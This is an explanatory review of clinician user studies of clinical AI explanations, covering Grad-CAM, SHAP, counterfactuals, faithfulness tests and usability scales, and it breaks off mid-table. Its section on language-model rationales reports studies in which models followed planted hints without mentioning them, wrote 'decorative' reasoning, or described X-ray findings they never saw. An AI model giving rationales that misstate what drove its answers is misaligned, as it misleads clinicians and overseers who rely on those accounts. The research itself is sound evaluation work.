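# User Studies of Clinical AI Explanations: Measuring Usability and Usefulness with Clinicians

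## What clinical AI explanations are and why they are tested with clinicians

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician predictions, alerts or recommendations about a particular patient. Many of these systems use machine-learning models with so many adjustable numbers that even their developers cannot tell from them why a patient received a particular score. Developers therefore often add an explanation, which is information shown beside the prediction and intended to tell the user why the system made it. The research field that produces such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. Researchers run user studies to find out whether the explanations help doctors. In these studies, people work with a system or its explanations while the researchers record their decisions, behaviour or opinions.

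One practical reason to want explanations in medicine is that a model can score well for the wrong reasons. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a guide for radiologists, gives examples from chest X-rays. Some pneumonia models relied on signs that the image came from a portable machine. Some models for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) relied on the chest drain, the tube used to treat it. A model that detects drains can do well on a test set full of treated patients but miss untreated ones. An explanation would be useful if it showed that the model was relying on the drain.

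### One X-ray, five explanations

Suppose a hospital doctor opens a feverish patient's chest X-ray and the software shows an 82% probability of pneumonia. The developer's choice of explanation determines what else appears on the screen.

The usual explanation for an image model's output is a heat map, a coloured overlay on the X-ray. Grad-CAM, the best-known method, starts from the pneumonia score and works backwards to the last layer of the neural network that still keeps track of position. It calculates how strongly the score responds to each visual feature in that layer, weights the features accordingly and adds them into one coarse map. The doctor might see a red patch over the lower right lung. The patch shows a location but not whether the score came from cloudy lung tissue, a rib or the edge of the heart. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical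 imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Grad-CAM appeared in 20, more than any other method.

Feature attributions put a number on each input. LIME cuts the X-ray into patches, blanks out different combinations of them, records how the score moves, and fits a simple model to the results; the patches with the largest weights become the explanation. SHAP borrows from game theory a rule for sharing a joint payoff fairly among players. It averages how much the prediction changes when a given input joins different combinations of the others, and the resulting contributions add up exactly:

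prediction = average prediction + contribution of input 1 + … + contribution of input *n*

If the pneumonia software also used the patient's record, the doctor might see a bar chart that starts at an average of 30 points. It might add 35 for the shadow on the lung, 12 for a temperature of 39°C and 9 for a raised white cell count, then subtract 4 because the patient is young, for a total of 82. (The numbers are invented.) The bars show how the model calculated its score, not what causes what. Paracetamol, for example, would shrink the temperature bar without treating the pneumonia. Barki, Chouchen and colleagues (2026), in *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics*, stress that SHAP captures only statistical association.

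A third option is to show a few earlier X-rays with known diagnoses that are similar to the new one by the model's own measure. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* that this follows how radiologists reason.

A counterfactual is the smallest change to the input that would flip the prediction. For an image such as a patient's X-ray, the software generates an altered version that the model would score as healthy, and the doctor compares it with the original. For laboratory values, it prints a table of hypothetical values. Doctors can easily mistake such a table for treatment advice. In interviews reported in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026), some heart specialists read separate scenarios as successive steps.

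Finally, a large language model can write a rationale, such as a sentence or two explaining that an opacity in the right lower lobe is consistent with pneumonia. The rationale reads like a colleague's report, which makes it both appealing and dangerous. Barki and colleagues warn that the step-by-step reasoning such models print is a narrative of apparent reasoning and does not show the process that generated the answer. Faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output, is also in doubt for heat maps and bar charts.

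Most of these explanations are post hoc, meaning that a second procedure computes them after the model is trained, and the model itself stays opaque. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, such as a shallow decision tree or a short list of weighted rules. For X-rays, a developer can build a network that first scores findings a radiologist would recognise and then derives the diagnosis from those scores alone, or one that classifies each image by comparing its parts with learned examples. Of the 371 cancer-imaging studies that Fotopoulos and colleagues mapped, 82% used post hoc methods, 6% used models interpretable by design and 12% combined the two. Post hoc methods are convenient because the developer does not have to change the model. Many developers have also assumed that making a model transparent reduces its accuracy, though *Explainable artificial intelligence in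 medical imaging* describes that trade-off as increasingly contested. Interpretable design makes it much more likely that the explanation matches the model, but doctors may still struggle to understand the explanation or make no better decisions with it.

### What an explanation is for

Which explanation is better depends on what the explanation is for. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, sorted 82 user studies by the purpose of the explanation, and a study could have more than one. In 50 of them, the explanation was for decision support, where the doctor wants to check the system's output before acting on it. In 24, it was for understanding the system's capabilities, meaning what it can do and when to rely on it.

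In nine studies, users hoped to learn about the disease or its risk factors. In three, physical therapists gave feedback to improve a model that assesses rehabilitation exercises. Only one study was an audit, in which health experts inspected a model and could remove any risk function they found problematic.

This scheme has no category for justifying a decision to somebody else, yet clinicians bring it up. Of the 15 professionals Haas and colleagues interviewed, four thought a SHAP chart would help them talk to patients, and two saw problems with that use. For conversations with colleagues, three thought it would help and two saw problems.

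An explanation can do one of these jobs well and another badly. A heat map that highlights a chest drain is useful to an auditor, who can send the model back. It gives a doctor on the ward a reason to ignore the prediction, but the doctor still has to make the diagnosis. A chart that reassures patients may reassure them equally well when the prediction is wrong. In their editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) ask what an explanation must enable a clinician, patient or healthcare organisation to understand and do. The right test depends on the answer. For checking, researchers need to know whether doctors accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones. For learning, they need to know whether a trainee later reads X-rays better without the software, and for auditing, whether the auditor finds the flaw.

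### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the field's standard scheme for such tests. Its three levels differ in who takes part and what they do.

| Level | Who takes part | Task | Example for the X-ray software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A computed stand-in for quality | Blank out the red patch and measure how far the pneumonia score falls |
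| Human-grounded | Lay people | A simplified task | Guess the model's output from the image and the explanation |
| Application-grounded | Real users | The real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the software's help |

Computed tests take few resources and are repeatable. *Explainability in action*, for instance, scores explanations of health-data models on properties such as fidelity, simplicity and robustness, and leaves tests with clinicians to future work. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider computed tests most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model. For human-grounded tests, they suggest having people pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what would have to change to get a different output.

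Clinician studies belong to the application-grounded level. Doshi-Velez and Kim count studies at this level even when the experts work on a simpler or partial version of the task, so a study of radiologists reading archived X-rays outside live patient care qualifies. Doshi-Velez and Kim also propose a demanding baseline, which is how well explanations written by humans help other people do the same task.

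Recruiting clinicians does not by itself make an evaluation application-grounded, though. Haas and colleagues planned an application-grounded evaluation but dropped the label because their prototype had not yet been deployed and the interviewees were not performing a real task. Studies with real users but no real task do not fit clearly into the scheme, and much of the clinical literature is of this kind. In 20 of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, clinicians evaluated the output with no formal comparison condition.

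A high score on a computed measure is a reason to test an explanation with clinicians, but it cannot replace that test until someone shows that the measure predicts success in the given task. Which measures predict success in which applications is an open problem, according to Doshi-Velez and Kim. Lay people are also poor substitutes for clinicians, because judging whether a red patch covers infected lung or a harmless shadow takes medical training. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded 18 papers from their review because the participants lacked relevant knowledge for the task.

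### What clinicians ask for

Interviews are the least expensive way to involve clinicians, and several groups have used them. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands for *Clinicians' Voice*, which also summarises earlier work. Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed 10 clinicians who knew AI tools. These clinicians valued feature attributions for drawing attention to the relevant facts about a patient, and wanted a certainty score with each prediction. They found similar cases less useful, because patients who look alike can have very different outcomes.

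Pathologists in a study by Cai and colleagues asked how conservative or liberal the tool's decisions were and what data it had learned from. Medical practitioners made similar requests in a study by Naiseh and colleagues. They also wanted to know how recent the model was, worried about extra work and asked for guidance on reading the explanations. None of the explanations on the doctor's X-ray screen contains this information, which is closer to what comes in the leaflet with a laboratory test.

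In the Dutch interviews, Röber and colleagues found that the simplicity for which feature attributions are usually promoted can make them hard to believe. The interviewees also worried about taking responsibility for a decision, even when they trusted the AI enough.

Haas and colleagues interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany. Each saw the same patient case, with a risk of worsening heart failure that a model had computed from seven laboratory values, and three explanations of that risk. Twelve of the 15 ranked the SHAP chart first. Counterfactuals came second on average and short if-then rules last; ten participants complained that the rules contained little clinically relevant information. The SHAP chart still lacked information they needed, such as normal ranges and trends over time. "An 83% probability alone tells me little," said one cardiologist,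 who would call the patient at once if told that the risk had risen tenfold. Haas and colleagues conclude that designers should combine a quick overview with optional detail. They used a convenience sample, one patient case and still images, and the interviewers first explained how to read each display.

A deeper limit of such interviews is that the explanations clinicians like may not be the ones that help them. Tonekaboni's interviewees were unenthusiastic about being shown similar cases. Yet in several of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, example-based explanations were associated with better objective results as well as better opinions. Heat maps and other attributions more often improved clinicians' impressions, and their effect on decisions was less clear. Interviews can help designers decide what to build, but finding out whether it works takes an experiment.

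### How seldom researchers test explanations with clinicians

Such experiments are rare across explainable AI. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found a human evaluation in 128 (0.7%) of the 18,254 papers they collected.

That figure is almost certainly too low. Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", which left 253 papers to check by hand. The search did not include the phrase "user study" or words such as "clinician" or "radiologist". They argue that even a tenfold undercount would put the share at only 7%. Nauta and colleagues reviewed about 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that about one in five evaluated with users. The true share is probably well above 1% but still a small minority.

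Reviews limited to medicine find more testing, but the amount varies widely. *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* (Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues, 2024) covers heart disease, Fotopoulos and colleagues cover cancer imaging, and *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* covers dentistry. Barki and colleagues quote another review, by Mohamed and colleagues, which covers all kinds of cancer studies.

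| Review | Studies | Share involving clinicians, experts or users |
|---|---|---|
| Salih and colleagues, cardiology | 213 | 11% used feedback from health professionals |
| Mohamed and colleagues, cancer | 69 | 17% involved clinicians at all |
| Fotopoulos and colleagues, cancer imaging | 371 | 28% had experts or users validate the explanations |
| *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* | 61 | 46% had clinicians or experts review the explanations; 26% ran a reader study |

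Much of the spread comes from what each review counts. Among the dental studies, nearly half had a clinician or other expert look over the explanations, but only about a quarter met the stricter standard of having readers assess cases or model outputs in a structured way.

Most existing tests are small. Among the imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, the median number of clinicians was 10, and only eight of the 51 studies had a low risk-of-bias rating. The reviewers rated any study with fewer than 10 clinicians as high risk, regardless of its design. Beyond imaging, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that about half of the purely quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer. With so few participants, researchers can miss a real gain in diagnostic accuracy or mistake the habits of two or three doctors for an effect of the explanation.

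## Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Even a large clinician study can measure the wrong thing if its designers confuse three properties of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing it seems to the reader. Usefulness is how much it improves decisions or work compared with the same prediction alone. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* because many researchers were confusing the two.

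None of these properties guarantees another. If a separate program is trained on doctors' written explanations and used to comment on each prediction, its comments will sound sensible, but nothing ties them to how the prediction arose. A heat map that highlights a chest drain is faithful if the model relied on the drain, but it looks absurd to a doctor. A heat map that highlights plainly infected lung may be both faithful and plausible but add nothing for a doctor who had already seen the infection.

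An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give a hypothetical example in which a system classifies texts and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users make better decisions because they trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlighted words had no part in any answer.

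Neither clinicians' opinions of an explanation nor their performance with it can establish that it is faithful. A radiologist who judges whether a heat map looks right is comparing it with where a radiologist would look. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change the input or the model and see what happens.

### Deleting inputs and randomising weights

If a heat map marks the parts of an image that matter to the model, removing those parts should change the output quickly. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran this deletion test on a model that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant:

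1. Compute the heat map and rank the patches of the image from most to least important.
2. Remove the top 5% of patches, run the model again and record its confidence.
3. Repeat in steps of 5% until nothing is left, plot the confidence at each step and measure the area under the curve. A small area means that confidence fell early, as it should if the map is faithful.
4. Do the same with the patches in random order. A map that does no better than this baseline gives no information about the model.

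An insertion test runs the other way, starting from an empty image and restoring the most important patches first.

The result depends heavily on how patches are removed. When Poolpol and colleagues blocked patches inside the network, excluding them from its calculations, the area was 0.512 for the random order and 0.336 for Grad-CAM. When they painted the patches black instead, the figures were 0.355 and 0.347, so the scores barely distinguished a good map from a random one. This is probably because black squares look like nothing in the training data, so the model's confidence collapses whichever patches are removed first. The ranking of the two best methods also changed with the removal method. Deletion scores could not be judged from the maps alone. In the malignant example that Poolpol and colleagues show, every method designed to explain a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion,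 yet the methods' scores differed substantially.

Another test leaves the image alone and damages the model. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. If a researcher replaces them with random numbers, a map that depends on what the model learned should change. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) and illustrated it with a model small enough to write down:

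f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

A gradient-based explanation of this model is the pair (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. Some popular methods for real networks failed the check. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among those whose maps did not depend on the weights. In a recent veterinary example, *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, randomising the last block of the network changed the predicted class for between a third and two thirds of the images, but the maps from a method called LeGrad still correlated above 0.93 with the originals. A doctor using such a map would see much the same picture whatever the model predicted.

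A saliency map that passes the check can still misrepresent how the model uses its weights, since passing shows only that the map depends on them. A failure is also inconclusive, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depended on the task and the images, and that guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the check.

### Testing a language model's stated reasoning

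A written rationale has no patches to rank, so researchers test its faithfulness by planting an influence and checking whether the text mentions it. In the usual hint test, they ask a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint that points to an option it didn't choose, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours that option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint evidently affected its answer, and a faithful rationale should mention it.

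*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models from 2025 (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5) on 100 medical exam questions. When given a wrong hint, the models chose the hinted option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but followed it just as readily. *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* (Moll, Graf and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on chest X-ray questions with planted text and image cues. It scored how well the models attributed their answers to what had influenced them, and proprietary models reached 25.0% and open-source models 1.4%.

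These rates are rough. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and notes that a model may also mention a hint that had no influence. The rates also depend on the scoring method. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automated judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning faithful and another pipeline rated 82.6%.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead edited clinically meaningful details in exam questions, such as changing "reports fever" to "does not report fever". When asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide. When the question was changed to ask about *chronic* mountain sickness, the model still wrote about the acute illness and gave the same answer. Across 11 open-weight models, the reasoning did not reflect the edit and the answer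 stayed the same in 72.9% of cases.

An unchanged answer is not necessarily wrong, and two clinicians who checked 197 of the edited questions found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. But the reasoning seldom mentioned the new detail, which should worry a doctor. The models might have used the detail without mentioning it, so Xu and colleagues also deleted, altered and reordered steps in the reasoning and let the models continue from there. Across 14 models, the median effect on accuracy was about zero. They call such reasoning decorative, meaning that it does not drive the answer. Calling it unfaithful would be a stronger claim, because the text would also have to misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Decorative reasoning may still help a reader check the answer.

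In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) obtained a more favourable result from models that answer questions about radiology images. They changed one detail in a model's own reasoning, such as left to right, and checked whether the answer followed. One model, LLaVA-Med, followed the change 33.3% of the time when they presented the edited text as outside evidence, and 73.5% of the time when they inserted it as the model's own preceding words. For MedGemma, the rates were 55.9% and 61.6%. These models' reasoning can therefore steer their answers, and a single test can badly understate how often. Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any method to be strictly faithful, and proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task and type of input.

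### An unreadable explanation and a fictitious one

If the pneumonia software printed every multiplication and addition that led from the X-ray to the score of 82%, the printout would be perfectly faithful. But it would run to millions of lines, and a doctor given it would decide no better than one given only the score, and more slowly if they tried to read it. A decision tree with thousands of branches has the same problem. Shortening the explanation makes it readable but less faithful, because any summary of a complicated calculation leaves something out. Designers therefore have to decide how much faithfulness to give up for an explanation that doctors can use.

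In the opposite case, the advice is correct and the explanation reads like a textbook, but the reasoning it gives did not produce the advice. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such a case in *Mirage*. They trained a small text-only language model on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored the leading image-reading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations of what the X-rays supposedly showed, and some of these were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. Because the model never received an X-ray, its answers could not have come from the findings it described. It had learned patterns in the wording of the questions.

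A doctor who follows such advice makes the right decision, and the rationale may have influenced it. For that patient, the rationale was both plausible and useful. The harm comes later, because the rationale gives the doctor a reason to trust the model on the next X-ray, although none of its advice has been based on an X-ray.

Models that do receive the image can behave in a similar way. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested six such systems by keeping the question fixed and swapping the X-ray for one from a patient with the opposite finding. LLaVA-Med answered yes to everything, another model changed its answers without regard to the finding, and the other four used the image but kept about half of their correct answers after the swap. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence for the reasoning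 printed beside it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), correct answers from clinical language models often had less faithful reasoning than incorrect ones, possibly because a model can answer a familiar question without the steps it writes down.

### When advice and explanation are right or wrong separately

None of these tests measures how doctors respond to a convincing explanation of wrong advice. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 85 doctors and medical students who had training in chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions. For each X-ray, the software suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and showed it alone (the prediction-only condition), with a heat map, with a written explanation, or with both. Participants rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely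 present. The advice was correct for 70% of the images.

Three radiologists had rated the factual correctness of each explanation from 1 to 7. Factual correctness can differ from the correctness of the advice, since a written explanation might accurately describe cloudy areas in both lungs but attribute them to the wrong disease. It is also distinct from faithfulness, which Kayser and colleagues did not measure. They chose the cases so that good and poor explanations accompanied both right and wrong advice.

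Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues separated the cases by the quality of the advice and the explanation. When the advice was wrong, participants with written explanations were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those with both text and heat maps, and 6.2 points less accurate than those with heat maps alone. If the advice was wrong but the written explanation was factually good, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the software than if they saw no explanation. When the advice was right but the explanation was factually weak, participants with written explanations were 6.6 points more accurate than those with heat maps, because they accepted the advice anyway.

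The combination of text and heat map helped most, provided that the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. When both were good or both were poor, participants who saw the combination were 6.3 points more accurate than with the advice alone. When they did not match, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. These results show in real clinicians the mechanism that Jacovi and Goldberg described in an imaginary system, where an explanation helps to the extent that it looks worse when the model is wrong. A developer who improves the wording of every explanation, including those for wrong predictions, could therefore make the model's errors harder for doctors to notice.

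Participants' preferences did not reflect any of this. On average, they ranked written explanations first and heat maps last, below no explanation. They also judged the model with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the model with text, although both used the same classifier. Participants took 43.1 seconds per image with text and heat map together, compared with 36.0 seconds with the advice alone.

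The experiment is unusually large for this field, and Kayser and colleagues preregistered its design. But the effects were only a few percentage points, and the participants worked online with archived images. The software was also wrong 30% of the time, so its explanations had far more chances to mislead than those of a more accurate model.

### When two explanations of one prediction disagree

A doctor normally sees one explanation of a model's prediction, but the developer had several methods to choose from. Those methods may give different causes for the same prediction, which researchers call the disagreement problem.

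Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a hospital alert goes off when either heart rate or breathing rate is high, and a patient has both. If a method removes one reading at a time, the alert stays on each time, so both readings get a contribution of zero. SHAP instead averages each reading's contribution over every order in which the readings can be added. Whichever reading is added first switches the alert on and the second adds nothing, so each gets half the credit. Both results are correct, but they measure different things, and a doctor who sees only one of the displays cannot tell which is being measured.

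The same problem affects tests of written reasoning. Afolabi and colleagues had models quote a passage of the exam question for each reasoning step, then blanked out one passage at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. Some of the other steps may also have mattered, since a second clue could have supported the same answer after the first was removed.

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient will trigger the hospital's early-warning score. For each of two patients, the screen listed the three main factors according to each of two explanation methods. For one patient, one method's top factor matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but none of the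 other method's factors did. For the other patient, both methods listed the vital sign that had set off the alarm but ranked it differently.

The discrepancies did not much bother the interviewees as long as the alert was accurate. They saw it as a prompt to examine the patient, whichever factor came first. "I would probably always take that seriously," a senior nurse said of an alert with a poor explanation. Three participants, however, warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion. Many wanted the explanation to agree with their own thinking, and a senior neonatal doctor preferred one of the methods because it fitted "my ground truth". That is a judgement of plausibility, and a developer who chose between methods on such grounds would pick the one that agreed with clinicians, whether or not it described the model.

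Rahman and colleagues presented only accurate predictions, so the interviews cannot show that disagreement between explanations is harmless. Such disagreement matters most when the alert is false and one of the explanations would have revealed the error.

### What only a study with users can reveal

A deletion test gives the same score whoever reads the explanation, so it cannot detect failures that come entirely from how the reader understands or uses it. The heart specialists who mistook separate counterfactual scenarios for successive steps were misreading displays that may have been computed correctly. Kayser and colleagues' participants could read the written explanations well enough, but the text persuaded them to accept wrong advice. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations that exposed a biased model did not protect clinicians from its errors.

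Clinicians may also ignore an explanation, and then it can't affect their decisions, however faithful it is. Half of Rahman and colleagues' interviewees asked for explanations that were simple, concise and optional. One senior nurse suggested where on the screen to put an explanation but wondered whether anyone would want it. The group saw little need for explanations for routine decisions such as allocating beds.

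Responses also vary with expertise. The intensive care staff expected junior colleagues to learn from explanations and senior ones to consult them mainly when the software contradicted their own view. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten lay people rate the same answers from three AI models to 30 questions that patients had posted online. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, while the lay people rated them all about equally well. Lay people tended to find the ChatGPT answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete.

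### How a small user study can pass an unfaithful explanation

User studies can also fail to reveal that an explanation is unfaithful. Suppose the pneumonia model relies on signs of the portable X-ray machine, but the rationale beside its score describes cloudy lung tissue. The hospital that supplies the study's images uses the portable machine mainly for its sickest patients, so the shortcut usually works. Ten doctors read 20 archived cases, and the model is right about 18 of them. The rationale persuades the doctors to accept the model's advice, and they diagnose more accurately than doctors who see only the score. The explanation is useful for those 20 cases, even though it misdescribes what the model relies on.

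The hospital then introduces the software on a ward where every patient has a portable X-ray. The model now reports pneumonia far too often, and its rationale describes cloudy lung each time. A faithfulness test could have exposed the problem in advance. If testers had covered the signs of the portable machine in the images and left the lungs untouched, the model's pneumonia score would have fallen.

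The number of cases limits what the doctors can discover. If an explanation misleads on a fraction *p* of patients, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases include none of them is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a failure affects 5% of patients, a study with 20 cases has a 36% chance of containing no example of it. Recruiting 100 doctors instead of ten does not help if they all read the same 20 cases. If one example does appear, averaging the results over all 20 cases can hide its effect.

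The choice of cases can completely hide a model's failure. One set of questions that Lotfinia and colleagues used contains only X-rays on which the finding is present. A model that answers yes to everything scores 100% on it, and doctors who tested its rationales on those images would never see it make a mistake. In the reader study in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), full written reasoning raised radiologists' confidence and shortened their reporting time, and Spitzer and colleagues found that some written rationales improved diagnosis. These benefits to readers do not show that the reasoning produced the models' answers.

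Explanations can also work less well for some patients than for others. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, checked heat maps on 1,345 mammogram views of cancers. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on or close to the cancer in 58% of views of non-dense breasts but only 44% of views of dense breasts, where tumours are harder to see. About half of that gap came from differences in the cases, mainly because cancers in dense breasts more often appeared as specks of calcium. The rest was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Whatever the cause, patients with dense breasts received poorer maps. The classifiers also relied less on the cancer itself in dense breasts, so a map that missed the tumour may sometimes have correctly shown that the model was relying on other parts of the image. Jaheen could separate these possibilities because computed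 tests can cover more than a thousand images, whereas a reader study with 20 cases might include only two or three cancers of a given type in dense breasts.

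## Usability: can clinicians read and use the explanation?

The doctor with the feverish patient may have a minute to look at the X-ray and everything the software shows beside it. Usability is about whether the explanation works in that minute. The international standard ISO 9241-11 defines usability as how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily particular users can reach particular goals with a product in a particular setting. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely they reach the goal, efficiency is how much time and effort it takes, and satisfaction is how well the experience meets their needs and expectations.

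Under this definition, an explanation is usable only for a particular user, goal and setting. A SHAP chart might suit a radiologist preparing for a case conference but confuse a tired junior doctor on a night shift. The researcher also has to specify the clinician's goal, which is usually to find out what drove the score and judge whether that makes sense for the patient.

An explanation can be usable without being useful. A doctor may read a heat map correctly in two seconds, like it, and then make the same diagnosis they would have made from the score alone.

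### Watching clinicians use an explanation

In a think-aloud session, a clinician works through a case while saying what they are looking at and thinking. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) used this method with two doctors, and the researcher spoke only if they fell silent for about ten seconds. In the timed recordings, the doctors spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP chart and more than 30 on a small decision tree. Think-aloud sessions catch confusion as it happens, which a questionnaire at the end can miss, but talking slows people down, so the times are rough.

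In a task-based interview, the researcher gives participants specific tasks and asks questions as they work. In *Towards Trustable Intelligent Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Leist, Profitlich and colleagues gave 11 ophthalmologists three tasks with a new eye-clinic system: summarise a patient's treatment so far, describe changes on the retinal scans, and decide on therapy. Eight missed being able to scroll through the slices of a scan, a problem that no test of faithfulness would have revealed.

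Researchers can test comprehension with questions that have right answers. For the invented bar chart of the pneumonia score, in which the patient's temperature added 12 points, a researcher could ask how much the temperature contributed, and then whether lowering it with paracetamol would make pneumonia less likely. A doctor who answers "12 points" and "yes" has read the bar correctly but mistaken a description of the model for a fact about the disease. A harder test is to show the doctor a new patient and ask what the model will predict. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues treat understanding an explanation and understanding the model as separate properties, because people can do the first without the second. In one study they reviewed, experts easily picked out the major and minor factors in the charts but did not feel that the charts explained the model.

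Researchers can also keep a log that records, for each error, the task, what the user concluded, what the display meant and whether the user noticed the mistake. For example, they would add an entry for each heart specialist who misread the counterfactual scenarios.

A handful of clinicians is enough to find the worst problems. A test with five clinicians has an 87% chance of revealing a flaw that affects one user in three, but only a 23% chance of revealing one that affects one in 20. Five clinicians are far too few to show that one display is better than another on average.

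### Scoring the questionnaires

The System Usability Scale (SUS) is a form with ten statements, which users answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable and the even-numbered ones unfavourable. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, give the standard scoring rule: subtract 1 from the answer to each favourable statement, subtract the answer to each unfavourable statement from 5, add up the results and multiply by 2.5. Here is an invented form from one doctor who tried the pneumonia software, with the statements shortened:

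| Statement | Answer | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. I would use it often | 4 | 4 − 1 | 3 |
| 2. It is needlessly complex | 3 | 5 − 3 | 2 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 4 | 4 − 1 | 3 |
| 4. I would need technical help | 2 | 5 − 2 | 3 |
| 5. Its functions fit together well | 4 | 4 − 1 | 3 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 2 | 5 − 2 | 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it fast | 5 | 5 − 1 | 4 |
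| 8. It is cumbersome | 3 | 5 − 3 | 2 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 3 | 3 − 1 | 2 |
| 10. I had a lot to learn first | 2 | 5 − 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | | 28 × 2.5 | **70** |

A System Usability Scale score of 70 is about average, since the usual benchmark for software is 68. It is not a percentage. Researchers can learn little from it about the explanation, because none of the scale's ten statements is about explanations, and the doctor may have been rating the menus or the loading time. To learn what the explanation contributes, a researcher would have to collect scores for the same software with and without it.

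The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures how demanding a task felt. Users rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each on a scale that researchers usually convert to 0–100. In the original version, users also compare the six dimensions in pairs to weight them. Many researchers skip that step and take the plain average, known as the raw TLX.

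Two other questionnaires evaluate explanations directly. Hoffman and colleagues' Explanation Satisfaction Scale has users rate whether they understand the explanation, whether it is satisfying, detailed and complete enough, and whether it helps them use the system and reach their goals. They also rate whether it shows how accurate the system is and when to trust it. The System Causability Scale, published by Holzinger, Carrington and Müller in 2020, has ten statements modelled on the SUS. Users rate, for example, whether the data included the relevant causal factors, whether they could adjust the level of detail, whether they understood the explanation without help and whether it fitted what they already knew. The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50.

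All ten statements on the causability scale are favourable, so a hurried doctor who ticks 5 for every statement gives the maximum score of 1.0. The same answers on the SUS would give a score of 50, because its favourable and unfavourable statements cancel out.

### What researchers measured in 82 healthcare studies

Half of the 82 user studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed were purely quantitative, 31 combined numbers with interviews or similar methods, and ten were purely qualitative. The reviewers sorted the measurements by the property each question measured, regardless of what the researchers called it. The table shows the most common properties and a few others that matter for usability.

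| Property | Studies | How researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | Mostly by asking users whether they understood |
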